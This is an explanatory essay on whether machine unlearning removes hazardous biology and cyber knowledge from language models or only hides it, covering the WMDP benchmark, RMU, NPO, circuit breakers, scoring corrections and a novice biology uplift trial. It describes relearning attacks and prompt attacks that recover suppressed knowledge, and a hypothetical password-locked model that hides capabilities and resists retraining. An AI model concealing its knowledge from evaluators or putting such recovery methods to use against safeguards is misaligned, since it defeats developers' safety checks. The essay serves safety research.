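# Whether dangerous technical knowledge is removed from language models or only hidden from the tests

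## The claim that dangerous technical knowledge can be removed

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The idea gained ground through privacy law, because a person may ask a company to delete their data after the company's model has already learned from it. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to language models, the systems behind chatbots, hoping to remove facts and methods in biology, chemistry or cyber security that could help someone cause serious harm.

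*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of knowledge that borders on the hazardous, and an unlearning method that sharply lowers a model's score on the test while preserving most of its general ability. On tests like this one, unlearning can push a model's score towards 25 percent, the level expected from guessing among four options. But the knowledge tends to come back with further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) states, citing nine studies, that several hundred steps of such training, or fewer, undo the existing techniques for making a model resist this kind of tampering. That seems too little training to teach a model a field from scratch, which suggests that much of the knowledge was never removed.

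### What training puts into a model

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine how the program turns input text into a prediction of the text that comes next. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls them "an enormous set of inscrutable numbers", and no line in the file contains a given fact that someone could delete. The program uses the weights and the input to compute temporary numbers called activations, which change with every word while the weights stay fixed. A method can therefore lower a test score by adjusting a few weights so that activations turn to noise on certain topics, without changing the weights that hold the facts.

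Pretraining is the long first phase of training, which gives the weights their values. The program predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a vast body of text, measures its error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen body of text, and each shift of the weights counts as one step. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models with fine-tuning, each step covered 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Three hundred such steps cover at most about ten million tokens, less than a fifty-thousandth of the pretraining text.

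Unlearning usually works with two collections of documents, a forget set whose content should be removed and a retain set whose content should be kept. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim as a system that should no longer "exhibit or retain" what the forget set contains, while performing as well as before on everything else. Not retaining the content is a much stronger requirement than not exhibiting it. A developer can check what a model exhibits by asking it questions, but the weights may still contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers.

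Unlearning is attractive as a safeguard because it is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals. Li and colleagues hope that a model without the knowledge would be of no use to an attacker even after the refusals fail. Removal matters even more for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and train them further, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

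### Who holds that technical knowledge is the easy case

On one view, technical hazard knowledge should be the easiest kind to remove, because it is precise, appears in a small number of specialist documents such as journal articles, and can be tested with questions that have agreed answers. Strategic knowledge is knowledge of people, institutions and the model's own situation that a system could use to deceive, persuade or plan against others. It looks much harder to isolate, because nearly everything people write contains some of it. For example, novels, emails and product reviews all show how people respond to flattery.

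None of the works discussed here states this contrast in full. Several hold a part of it, and the parts do not line up.

O'Brien and colleagues found that models pretrained without certain biology texts still lacked the filtered knowledge after heavy retraining, whereas other groups who had filtered out toxic text got no comparable protection. They speculate that this is because scientific and engineering facts are "precise in nature" and come from a small subset of the training documents. But they contrast facts with propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text, and knowledge of people is not a propensity. It is also unclear how small the subset is. The forget set for the biology part of Li and colleagues' test holds 24,453 documents, yet the keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues built from it removed 8.42 percent of all pretraining documents. Many of those were probably false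 positives, since a trained classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the keywords had flagged in the last phase of training. In the post that accompanied the paper, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the team expected better filters to remove far less.

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge from capabilities. They argue that single facts tend to be local, while a capability grows out of many pieces of knowledge and so is spread more widely across the weights. By this distinction, some technical knowledge is easy to remove, such as a specific chemical fact, and some is hard, such as the ability to assemble a security exploit from basic programming concepts. Barez and colleagues also list a model's knowledge of its own situation, which is clearly strategic knowledge, among the things that unlearning might usefully remove.

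In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger sorts knowledge by another criterion, whether a model could work it out again by itself. Each of his groups includes both technical and strategic knowledge. He thinks a model could hardly rediscover virology, or facts about who runs the AI laboratory and where the laboratory stands geopolitically. He thinks it could probably rediscover known classes of software vulnerability and known persuasion strategies if it had enough thinking time.

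Kumar and Garrabrant give the best statement of the claim that strategic knowledge is present in everything. They asked whether advanced AI could do without models of human beings, and they doubt that it could do so easily. Even an abstract puzzle carries information about the people who designed it, and a city's transit system is planned for human passengers. They think an AI trained in an artificially generated world would be much less likely to form a model of people than one trained on human text and video. Language models are trained on human text.

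The post *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* makes nearly the opposite argument. To deceive its overseers, a model would need information about how training works, what evaluators look for and how they might inspect its internals. Most of that material is in two online forums and machine-learning preprints, and the author guesses that excluding these sources would remove about 80 percent of it. Neither side has data. They may both be right, since Kumar and Garrabrant have general psychology in mind and the post is about audit methods, which are a more specialised subject.

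Dangerous knowledge may be harder to remove in some technical fields than in others. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien says it is plausibly difficult to filter out offensive cyber knowledge without harming a model's ordinary software engineering ability, though he adds that he once thought the same about biology.

### Three senses of "removed"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "removed", which covers at least three conditions:

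1. Low score: the model answers questions on the topic no better than a guesser would.
2. High cost of recovery: someone who holds the weights needs a lot of training, data or money to bring the knowledge back.
3. No information left: no procedure applied to the weights, however clever, yields the answers more reliably than the model's permitted knowledge would allow by itself.

Erasure leaves none of the information in the weights, whereas suppression leaves it there but stops the model from outputting it under ordinary questioning.

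A harmless example illustrates the difference between failing a test and lacking the knowledge it tests. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the founding years of a few hundred organisations, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, which was founded in 1863. Before unlearning, the model picks 1863 from four options. Afterwards it picks more or less at random and scores 25 percent over the whole set, so by this test it has forgotten the founding years.

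It had been unclear whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights or only makes it harder to reach, so Deeb and Roger built an evaluation to test this. For example, a model might be trained to forget the founding years of various organizations, then fine-tuned on half of those years, such as those of universities and football clubs, and asked about the other half, including that of the Red Cross. The founding year of a football club gives no information about when the Red Cross was founded. If the model now gets most of the held-out years right, the fine-tuning cannot have supplied them, so they must have been in the weights throughout. The fine-tuning only restored the model's use of them. The test needs many facts because one correct answer could be luck. One of Deeb and Roger's data sets consists of major events and the years in which they happened.

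In the Red Cross example, a model that never picked 1863 would score zero, which is lower than guessing, and its avoidance of that year would show that the weights still distinguish it from the others. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the information is missing. A similar worry in the discussion below Roger's post is that if every fact a model held on a topic had become its opposite, an attacker could reverse the answers. A model could also infer that the Red Cross was founded in the years just after 1859 if it still knew that the organization grew out of the battle of Solferino that year. Barez and colleagues raise the same difficulty for hazardous material, which a model might rebuild from the harmless knowledge it retains.

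A method can greatly increase the training needed to recover removed knowledge and still leave the total small. *DETER* (2026) reports experiments with ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, in models of up to about one billion weights. At the largest size, a model pretrained on filtered data needed only 0.10 million tokens of medical text to match the prediction error of an unfiltered model. A model whose pretraining had also worked actively against medical knowledge needed 2.09 million, about twenty times as much but still only 0.010 percent of its pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted recovery through some 300 million tokens, concede that even this is not very much for anyone with the computers and skill to start. They expect the main obstacle to be good data, since the WMDP data sets and questions cost more than $200,000 to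 make.

A model that quickly picks up dangerous knowledge during retraining may not have had it before. Even a model that has never read any medicine may learn quickly from medical texts, which is why Deeb and Roger score the model only on facts that the retraining leaves out. A model could also resist retraining while still holding the knowledge. The discussion below Roger's post describes a hypothetical model that answers hazardous questions only after a secret password and resists all further training. Retraining tests would fail to detect the information still in its weights. Roger doubts that anyone can make a model resist training so well, and his case for testing by retraining depends on his being right about this.

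### The artifact hypothesis

Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score on their test likely lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use. Under the artifact hypothesis, this inference is unreliable because suppressed knowledge looks erased on question tests, which makes technical hazard knowledge seem easier to remove than it is. If strategic knowledge has no comparable tests, some of the apparent difference in how easily the two kinds can be removed comes from the tests and would shrink under a stricter measure.

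Li and colleagues also report that neither adversarial prompts nor linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, could recover the unlearned knowledge. Roger replies that such checks cover only the attacks people have thought of so far, and that a new prompt may still recover it. Barez and colleagues think that methods that rely on fine-tuning typically mask a capability and leave the underlying patterns in the network largely untouched. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the tests themselves miss knowledge that resurfaces when someone rewords a question or asks it indirectly. When rewording is enough to recover the knowledge, a low score is misleading even if no one modifies the unlearned model's weights.

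The hypothesis does not rule out that some method could erase technical knowledge, and it implies nothing about how hard strategic knowledge is to erase. Retraining an unlearned model on some founding years could refute it. If the model could still only guess the others, its low score before retraining would have correctly indicated that the knowledge was gone.

### Three claims inside the asymmetry

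"Technical knowledge is easier to remove" bundles together three claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

The best supported of these claims is that technical knowledge is easier to measure than strategic knowledge. Roger remarks that raw facts are often the easiest thing to evaluate. Experts can agree on the answer to a virology question, but they can also agree on who runs a particular AI laboratory. The advantage therefore applies to facts of any kind, including some strategic knowledge.

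The artifact hypothesis most directly challenges the claim that technical knowledge is easier to remove after training than strategic knowledge. Deeb and Roger tried several unlearning techniques on three sets of facts that models had learned in pretraining, including the WMDP questions. After retraining, no technique came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts. Roger concludes that current unlearning is much closer to teaching a model to refuse than to removing information. On this evidence, technical knowledge is not easy to remove, whether or not strategic knowledge is harder.

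Keeping dangerous technical knowledge out of training is different from removing it afterward, and it has had real success. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, pretrained models on data from which a classifier had removed harmful weapons-related text. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to the random-guessing baseline, and useful abilities survived. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering out single tokens rather than whole documents left models ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method did. These results don't support the claim that knowledge can be removed after training. A fact that comes from few documents is easier to withhold, but we can infer little from that about how the weights store it once the model has trained on them. Chen and colleagues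 filtered out text about weapons and O'Brien and colleagues text about biology, so neither experiment shows whether strategic knowledge would have been harder to keep out.

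## What multiple-choice hazard tests measure

Much of the evidence for and against unlearning comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in March 2024. The team included staff of the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit research organisation), the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, along with academics from more than a dozen universities. The test has 3,668 four-option questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cyber security and 408 chemistry.

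A public test of dangerous knowledge would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover material one step away from it. Li and colleagues looked for facts that are prerequisites for the hazardous knowledge, closely related to it, or a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked every question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concerns lay. The team also took legal advice on whether the release complied with US export controls.

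Most of the biology questions test knowledge of facts, while about 880 of the cyber questions involve reading machine code, program functions or network packets, which is closer to a skill. A single score for "technical knowledge" therefore mixes the facts and capabilities that Barez and colleagues distinguish.

Li and colleagues, who built the test, tried to unlearn only two of its three technical fields, biology and cybersecurity. They were less certain that the safety benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities, so they kept the chemistry questions for measurement, where they served as an informal control. Their method, RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. It lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about 7 billion weights, from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, while the chemistry score stayed at 45.8 percent.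 Their doubt about unlearning chemistry counts slightly against the view that technical knowledge is the easy case.

### Scoring and the correction for guessing

To score a model, a program gives it each question with the options labelled A to D. The model assigns every possible next token a number called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. The program takes whichever of the four letters has the highest logit as the model's answer.

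A model that would refuse a question in conversation still ranks the four answer letters, so refusal training does not necessarily lower its score. The scoring program also counts only the top-ranked letter. If unlearning moves the correct answer from just ahead of the others to just behind one of them, the model gets no credit for the question, even though its logits still rank the correct answer above the other two.

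A blind guesser gets a quarter of the questions right, so a score of 31.2 percent does not mean that a model knows 31.2 percent of the answers. The usual correction assumes that the model knows a share *k* of the answers and gets all of those right. On the remaining questions it guesses, and one guess in four succeeds. The expected score *p* is then

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25,

and solving for *k* gives

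*k* = (*p* − 0.25) / 0.75.

For Zephyr-7B's original biology score, *k* = (0.637 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 52 percent known. After unlearning, it is (0.312 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 8 percent. Repeated evaluations of one model can differ by a point or so, but that changes *k* little here. Scores of 64.4 and 29.9 percent would give about 53 and 7 percent. The correction makes unlearning look more thorough, because the raw score only halves while *k* falls by more than four fifths. The remaining 8 percent is probably not luck, since a model that guessed on all 1,273 questions would typically score only about 1.2 points away from 25 percent.

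The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing. A model that could rule out two wrong options on every question and then guessed between the other two would score 50 percent. The formula would give *k* = 33 percent, even though the model had only partial knowledge of each answer.

A more serious problem is the assumption that a model always shows what it knows. Suppose that a model holds the answers to a share *K* of the questions but shows only a fraction *s* of that knowledge, and guesses everywhere else. Its expected score is

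*p* = *sK* + (1 − *sK*) × 0.25,

and the correction returns *sK* rather than *K*. One score cannot separate the two factors. If Zephyr-7B lost about five sixths of its hazardous biology and showed all the rest, it would score 31.2 percent. If it lost nothing and showed only about a sixth, it would also score 31.2 percent.

For a model that nobody has trained to hide anything, *s* is probably close to 1 and the formula gives a fair estimate. Unlearning may change *s*, so the correction is least reliable for unlearned models, whose scores people most want to interpret.

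### Answers that give themselves away

Assuming that a model guesses blindly when it doesn't know the answer can also overstate its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent on the biology questions. The guessing formula converts that score to 28 percent knowledge, even though the rule uses no biology. Correct answers are probably longer because careful question writers add the qualifications that make them correct.

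A model that knew no hazardous biology but was good at taking tests could score well above 25 percent. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2 percent after unlearning, far below what the length rule would have scored. The score doesn't show whether the model had never made much use of such cues or the unlearning also stopped it from using them. In the second case, the method disrupted the model's handling of questions on the topic, beyond any facts it removed.

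O'Brien and colleagues made two repaired versions of the biology test. For the first, they showed three other language models only the four answer options and discarded every question that all three answered correctly. This removed 405 of the original 1,273 questions and left 868. If the models had guessed at random and independently, all three would have been right on about one question in 64, or about 20 in total. The models may share guessing habits, but most of the discarded questions probably had options that gave away the answer.

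The second version does not show the model the options. Instead, the program measures how probable the model rates each answer as a continuation of the question, corrects for length because longer texts are less probable, and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Dropping questions that make no sense in this form, such as those whose answer is "all of the above", leaves 1,076. The model can no longer compare the options, so most of the tricks for multiple-choice tests stop working. Filtered models, which were trained without most of the relevant texts, scored at chance on this version. On the 868-question version, they scored slightly higher than models that had gone through a leading suppression method, as one would expect if a model without the knowledge can still get some help from the options.

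Even the repaired tests may allow shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to insert false information into biology papers, then trained some of their models on the result, expecting this to make hazardous knowledge harder to acquire. In many cases the filtered models' scores rose instead. Since false documents should not teach true facts, the team suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at picking up cues in the questions.

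Both repairs remove unearned marks but do not add marks for knowledge that a model has and does not show, so they only give a cleaner estimate of *sK* for a suppressed model.

### Equal scores, different models

Li and colleagues tried probes and adversarial prompts, and also fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B model on the cyber security forget set until its prediction error levelled off. Its score on the cyber questions recovered. They regard this as outside RMU's intended use, because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning as the last step before release. The fine-tuning may also have retaught the model the answers, since the forget set covers the same topics as the questions.

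Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya extended the benchmark in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (August 2026), under the name WMDP++. They applied five unlearning methods to two models and added two measurements to the usual ones. The first is an unlearned model's highest score across several attempts to extract the knowledge with prompts. The second is accuracy on "boundary" questions, which cover safe knowledge that closely resembles the hazardous kind. The table shows some of their biology results as percentages of correct answers. The SimNPO method trains a model directly against producing the unwanted text.

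| Model | Hazard questions | Highest score under attack | General knowledge (MMLU) | School and college biology | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | – | 60.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B after RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 26 |
| Llama-3-8B after SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 37.1 | 41.9 | 29 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |

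The two unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B score about one point apart under direct questioning, where both appear successful, but 32 points apart under attack. For the SimNPO version, the guessing formula gives *k* of about 1 percent before the attacks and 47 percent afterwards, compared with 59 percent for the original model. Most of the knowledge that seemed gone was evidently still in the weights. Taking the best of several attacks favours the attacker a little, but not enough to explain the 34-point rise in the SimNPO version's score.

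Diamant and colleagues treat the low figure for RMU as a sign of robust removal, but the rest of that row makes this doubtful. The same model lost 20 points on general knowledge, and its score on school and college biology fell by half. A model that can hardly answer school biology will also do badly on hazardous biology under attack, even if its weights still contain the hazardous knowledge. The highest score under attack can also be lower than the best the model can do. Zephyr-7B after SimNPO scored 45.6 percent when asked directly but only 41.4 percent under the most successful attack, so the attacks they tried made the model worse at answering.

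### Damage that general tests miss

Developers usually use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that include law, history and virology, to check that unlearning has left other knowledge intact. In Li and colleagues' experiments, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent, but its score in introductory virology fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, which is close to guessing, and in computer security from 65.0 to 45.0 percent. Such losses are hard to see in an average over many subjects. If every subject counted equally, the drop in virology would lower the overall score by less than half a point.

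Li and colleagues report these losses openly and ask for more precise methods. The boundary questions suggest that checking biology separately from the overall score is not enough to detect such losses. Diamant and colleagues sorted the hazard questions into 25 categories per field and had a language model, GPT-5.2, write four safe questions in each category, which gave 100 for biology and 100 for cyber security. After RMU, Zephyr-7B was only three points worse on school and college biology, but its score on the boundary questions fell from 98 to 47 percent. Someone using the model for legitimate work in microbiology would notice the damage at once, but neither the overall score nor the school and college biology scores would reveal it.

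The boundary questions also have weaknesses. A human expert checked the cyber security set, but the biology set relies on a language model's judgement because expert checking would have taken too much specialist time. The original models answer nearly all of the boundary questions correctly, but only about two thirds of the hazard questions. The boundary questions are therefore probably either easier than "expert-level" implies or worded in a way that gives the answers away. With 100 questions, a score near the middle of the range has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That is far too small to explain a fall from 98 to 47, but it makes small differences between methods meaningless.

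Collateral damage is also evidence about whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden. If a method removed particular hazardous facts, closely related harmless facts should mostly survive. If the model gets those wrong too, the weights may store the two kinds of fact so closely together that no method could separate them, which would count against the idea that technical knowledge is easy to isolate. Alternatively, the method may have taught the model to recognise a topic and stop working properly whenever it comes up. A low hazard score would then reflect the subject of the question more than whether the model still has the answer. The second explanation seems more likely for a method like RMU, which never deals with individual facts, but the scores alone don't show which is correct.

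### From a quiz score to danger

Even a perfect measure of what a model knows would not measure how dangerous it is. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score may know many separate facts and still lack the reasoning needed to combine them into a working plan.

The test developers also compared the public questions with 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is reasonable evidence that a model's score on the public questions predicts its score on the withheld ones. But both sets are quiz questions written by the same project. Their agreement doesn't show whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only suppressed answers on the topic, since either would lower both scores together.

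Evidence about what people can do with a model is much scarcer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The team chose these models for their strong results on biology benchmarks.

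Four people in the group with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). On growing cells, the task where the models seemed to help most, 68.8 percent succeeded with them and 55.3 percent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tests in an unplanned analysis and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect and a lower chance of success with the models.

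The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent in the internet group and 40 percent in the language-model group. With the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The language-model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. The results suggest that models with excellent benchmark scores gave these novices some help, though probably not a great deal, and less than their scores would have led one to expect. The experts and experienced forecasters whom the team surveyed had expected the models to raise the completion rate from 12 to 27 percent.

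Hong and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap. Specialists write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants who used them more did not do better. Some laboratory knowledge is also hard to convey in text, such as what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

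The trial did not test the effect of unlearning, so it cannot show how much safer unlearning would make a model. It does give a rough upper limit on the benefit for people like these participants, because removing a model's knowledge could at most take away the modest advantage the model gave them. The limit may not hold for newer models or for trained biologists, who can catch a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

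## How unlearning methods lower the test score

Unlearning is fine-tuning with an unusual objective. A developer chooses a loss function, which scores the model's behaviour on some text as a single number, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that number. If a model can reach a low loss while its weights still hold a fact, training need not remove the fact. The losses in gradient difference and negative preference optimisation (NPO) measure the model's text predictions, while those in RMU and circuit breaking measure its activations.

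### Making the text less probable

Pretraining raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it reads. The simplest idea for unlearning is to do the opposite on the forget set, which researchers call gradient ascent. Gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on the retain set. Its loss is

*L* = mean over the forget set of log π(*y*|*x*) − λ × mean over the retain set of log π(*y*|*x*).

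Here *x* is some text, *y* is the text that follows it, and π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model assigns to *y* after *x*. The logarithm is zero for a probability of 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The positive number λ sets how much the retain set counts. Making *L* smaller lowers probabilities on the forget set and raises them on the retain set. By default, every weight in the model can change, because the formula doesn't restrict training to particular layers.

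Suppose that *x* is a question about the founding year of the Red Cross and *y* is 1863. If the original model assigns 1863 a probability of 0.8, the logarithm is about −0.2. A model without information about the year might spread its probability over a hundred plausible years, so 1863 would get about 0.01, with a logarithm of −4.6. But the loss keeps falling as the probability drops, and at 0.0001 the logarithm is −9.2. To reach a loss that far below what forgetting would produce, the model must either avoid 1863 specifically, which depends on information about the right year, or predict text that makes no sense as an answer.

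Gradient ascent also doesn't retrace the path the model took in learning. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that it starts a new path, which leaves the model's underlying representations largely intact. They found no method in the families they reviewed that makes a model equivalent to one trained without the forget set.

Used alone, gradient ascent soon ruins a model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, trace the problem to the size of the corrections. In ordinary training, the corrections shrink as the predictions improve. In gradient ascent they stay large even after the model has stopped predicting the unwanted text, so the weights keep moving and the output turns to gibberish. NPO adds a brake:

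*L* = (2/β) × mean over the forget set of log(1 + *r*^β), where *r* = π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*).

π₀ is the original model's probability for the same text, and β is a positive number that sets how strong the brake is. As π falls far below π₀, the ratio *r* approaches zero, the logarithm approaches log 1 = 0, and there is little left to gain. Compared with gradient ascent, NPO multiplies the push from each example by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β). This factor is 1 at the start. With β = 1, it drops to 0.02 once the probability has fallen a hundredfold.

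As β approaches zero, NPO turns into plain gradient ascent. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied NPO to hazardous biology with β at 0.05. At that setting, the factor that scales down NPO's updates is still 0.89 after a text's probability has fallen a hundredfold, so the updates stay large until late in training. The model collapsed in their first attempts, and they added a retain loss like the one in gradient difference.

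NPO is more stable than earlier methods. Zhang and colleagues tried it on TOFU, a test in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 fictitious authors and then has to forget some of them. Earlier methods had difficulty making the model forget 10 percent of the authors without ruining it, while NPO gave reasonable results at 50 percent or more. However, NPO's loss is lowest when the model never produces the text it is meant to forget, which is possible even if the weights still hold the content.

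### Disturbing the activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes new activations from those of the layer before. RMU ignores the model's output and works on the activations at one chosen layer. Its loss is

*L* = mean over forget-set tokens of ‖*h* − *cu*‖² + α × mean over retain-set tokens of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖².

For each token, *h* is the list of activations at that layer in the model being trained, and *h*₀ is the same list in a frozen copy of the original model. The random direction *u* stays fixed throughout training, and *c* sets how far along it the activations should go. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences, and α sets the weight of the retain set. The first term trains the model to produce the same meaningless activations on every hazardous token, while the second trains it to leave the activations on other text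 as they were.

Li and colleagues found that they needed to change weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, RMU changes the weights in layers 5 to 7 and leaves those in the other 29 unchanged. Any facts stored in the later layers are certainly still there, although those layers no longer receive the activations needed to retrieve them. We don't know how much of the hazardous biology is stored there. But Łucki and colleagues could read correct answers off the original model's activations only at about layer 19, which suggests that much of the processing that produces those answers happens after layer 7.

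Li and colleagues also describe a variant that uses a meaningful direction instead of a random one. They take the activations for a prompt that calls the model a novice in some topic, subtract those for a prompt that calls it an expert, and push the activations on hazardous text along the difference. This lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5 to 29.3 percent and its MMLU score from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, almost exactly the same results as RMU with a random direction. The biology score therefore probably falls because the activations are displaced, regardless of what the direction means.

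The choice of retain set helps explain the damage to neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers to use as the retain set, but general Wikipedia text worked better, because a retain set too close to the forget set retaught the model the unlearned material. With Wikipedia text, the second term of the loss did little to protect subjects such as introductory virology.

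Circuit breaking has no random target. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, turn the activations on harmful text away from their old direction instead. The loss is

*L* = *a* × max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀)) + *b* × ‖*h* − *h*₀‖,

with the first term computed on harmful text and the second on the retain set. The cosine is 1 when the new activations point the same way as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the larger of zero and the cosine stops the push once they reach a right angle. During training the weight *a* falls to half its starting value, while *b* rises from zero to the same level.

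This method freezes the original weights and trains only adapters, which are small sets of numbers added to those weights. Someone who has the adapters as a separate file can leave them out and get the original model back. A developer can merge the adapters into the weights before release, but they are still a correction with a simple structure on top of everything the model had learned.

Zou and colleagues aimed to stop harmful answers, and they measured how often models gave them. Across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, Mistral-7B's average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from 76.7 to 9.8 percent. Its score for conversational quality fell only slightly, from 7.60 to 7.53. These are good results for a safeguard, but suppressing the knowledge without removing it could also produce them.

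### The scores that looked like removal

In 2024, RMU appeared to have removed dangerous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. The table shows the accuracies that Łucki and colleagues measured before they tried to recover the knowledge. They included direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model to prefer one response over another, as an example of refusal training.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
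|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 58.1 |
| After RMU | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| After NPO with a retain loss | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| After refusal training (DPO) | 27.9 | 49.7 |

People understandably took RMU for a breakthrough, since earlier methods had done far worse. In Li and colleagues' comparison, LLMU, a gradient-ascent method, lowered the biology score only from 65.5 to 59.5 percent. It also lowered the MMLU score by 13 points and the conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00.

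NPO reached the same biology score as RMU but lowered the MMLU score by six points. Some of the difference between the two methods may come from tuning, because Łucki and colleagues used the RMU model its developers had published but trained the NPO model themselves after a limited search for good settings.

Later work on a newer model found the reverse, with NPO lowering MMLU scores less than RMU. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to Llama-3.1-8B, which starts at 65.1 percent on MMLU. After unlearning biology, the RMU model scored 45.5 percent and the NPO model 51.9 percent. After unlearning cyber security, they scored 52.8 and 60.6 percent. RMU's well-known one-point drop is therefore specific to Zephyr-7B and the settings RMU's developers chose for it.

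The refusal-trained model had the lowest biology score in the table, although hardly anyone would claim that refusal training removes knowledge. Its score was low because it had been trained against the letter of the correct answer in the test's own multiple-choice format. Łucki and colleagues had a language model write multiple-choice questions from the hazardous documents, and trained Zephyr-7B to prefer a refusal to the correct option. For NPO, they used the same questions and trained the model to suppress the correct option.

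The chemistry scores fit this explanation. Nobody had trained these models to forget chemistry, yet the chemistry score was 37.0 percent after NPO on biology and 28.6 percent after refusal training on biology, compared with about 46 percent after RMU. Some of the drop in the biology scores may therefore reflect a change in how the models answer multiple-choice science questions in general. This doesn't explain RMU's low biology score, because RMU trains on running text and didn't lower the chemistry score.

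### A topic detector is enough

Training could minimize RMU's loss without changing any of the facts stored in the model's later layers. It could do this by giving the model a switch that replaces the activations with *cu* when the text is about hazardous biology and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Then *h* would equal *cu* on the forget set and *h*₀ on the retain set, so both terms of the loss would be zero, their minimum.

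Circuit breaking allows an even gentler solution, in which a model could satisfy the loss perfectly without losing information from its activations, let alone from its weights. Suppose a token has only two activations, 3 and 1. Swapping them and changing one sign gives −1 and 3. Multiplying the old and new values pairwise and adding the results gives 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so the new activations are at right angles to the old ones and the loss on this token is zero. Anyone who knows the rule can reverse it to recover the original values. The same method works for thousands of activations, taken two at a time.

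For gradient difference and NPO, the switch could steer the output towards irrelevant words whenever the topic came up. Zhang and colleagues note that a model that always outputs "I don't know" has, in a certain sense, forgotten well, but is useless for everything else. A model that gave this answer only on the forget set's topic would pass both checks.

Training a model to switch its behavior when a topic comes up is probably easier than erasing thousands of separate facts. The documents in a forget set share a topic, so one change triggered by that topic lowers the loss on all of them at once. Training may still erase the facts, but the losses don't require it, so experiments are needed to determine what a given method does inside a model.

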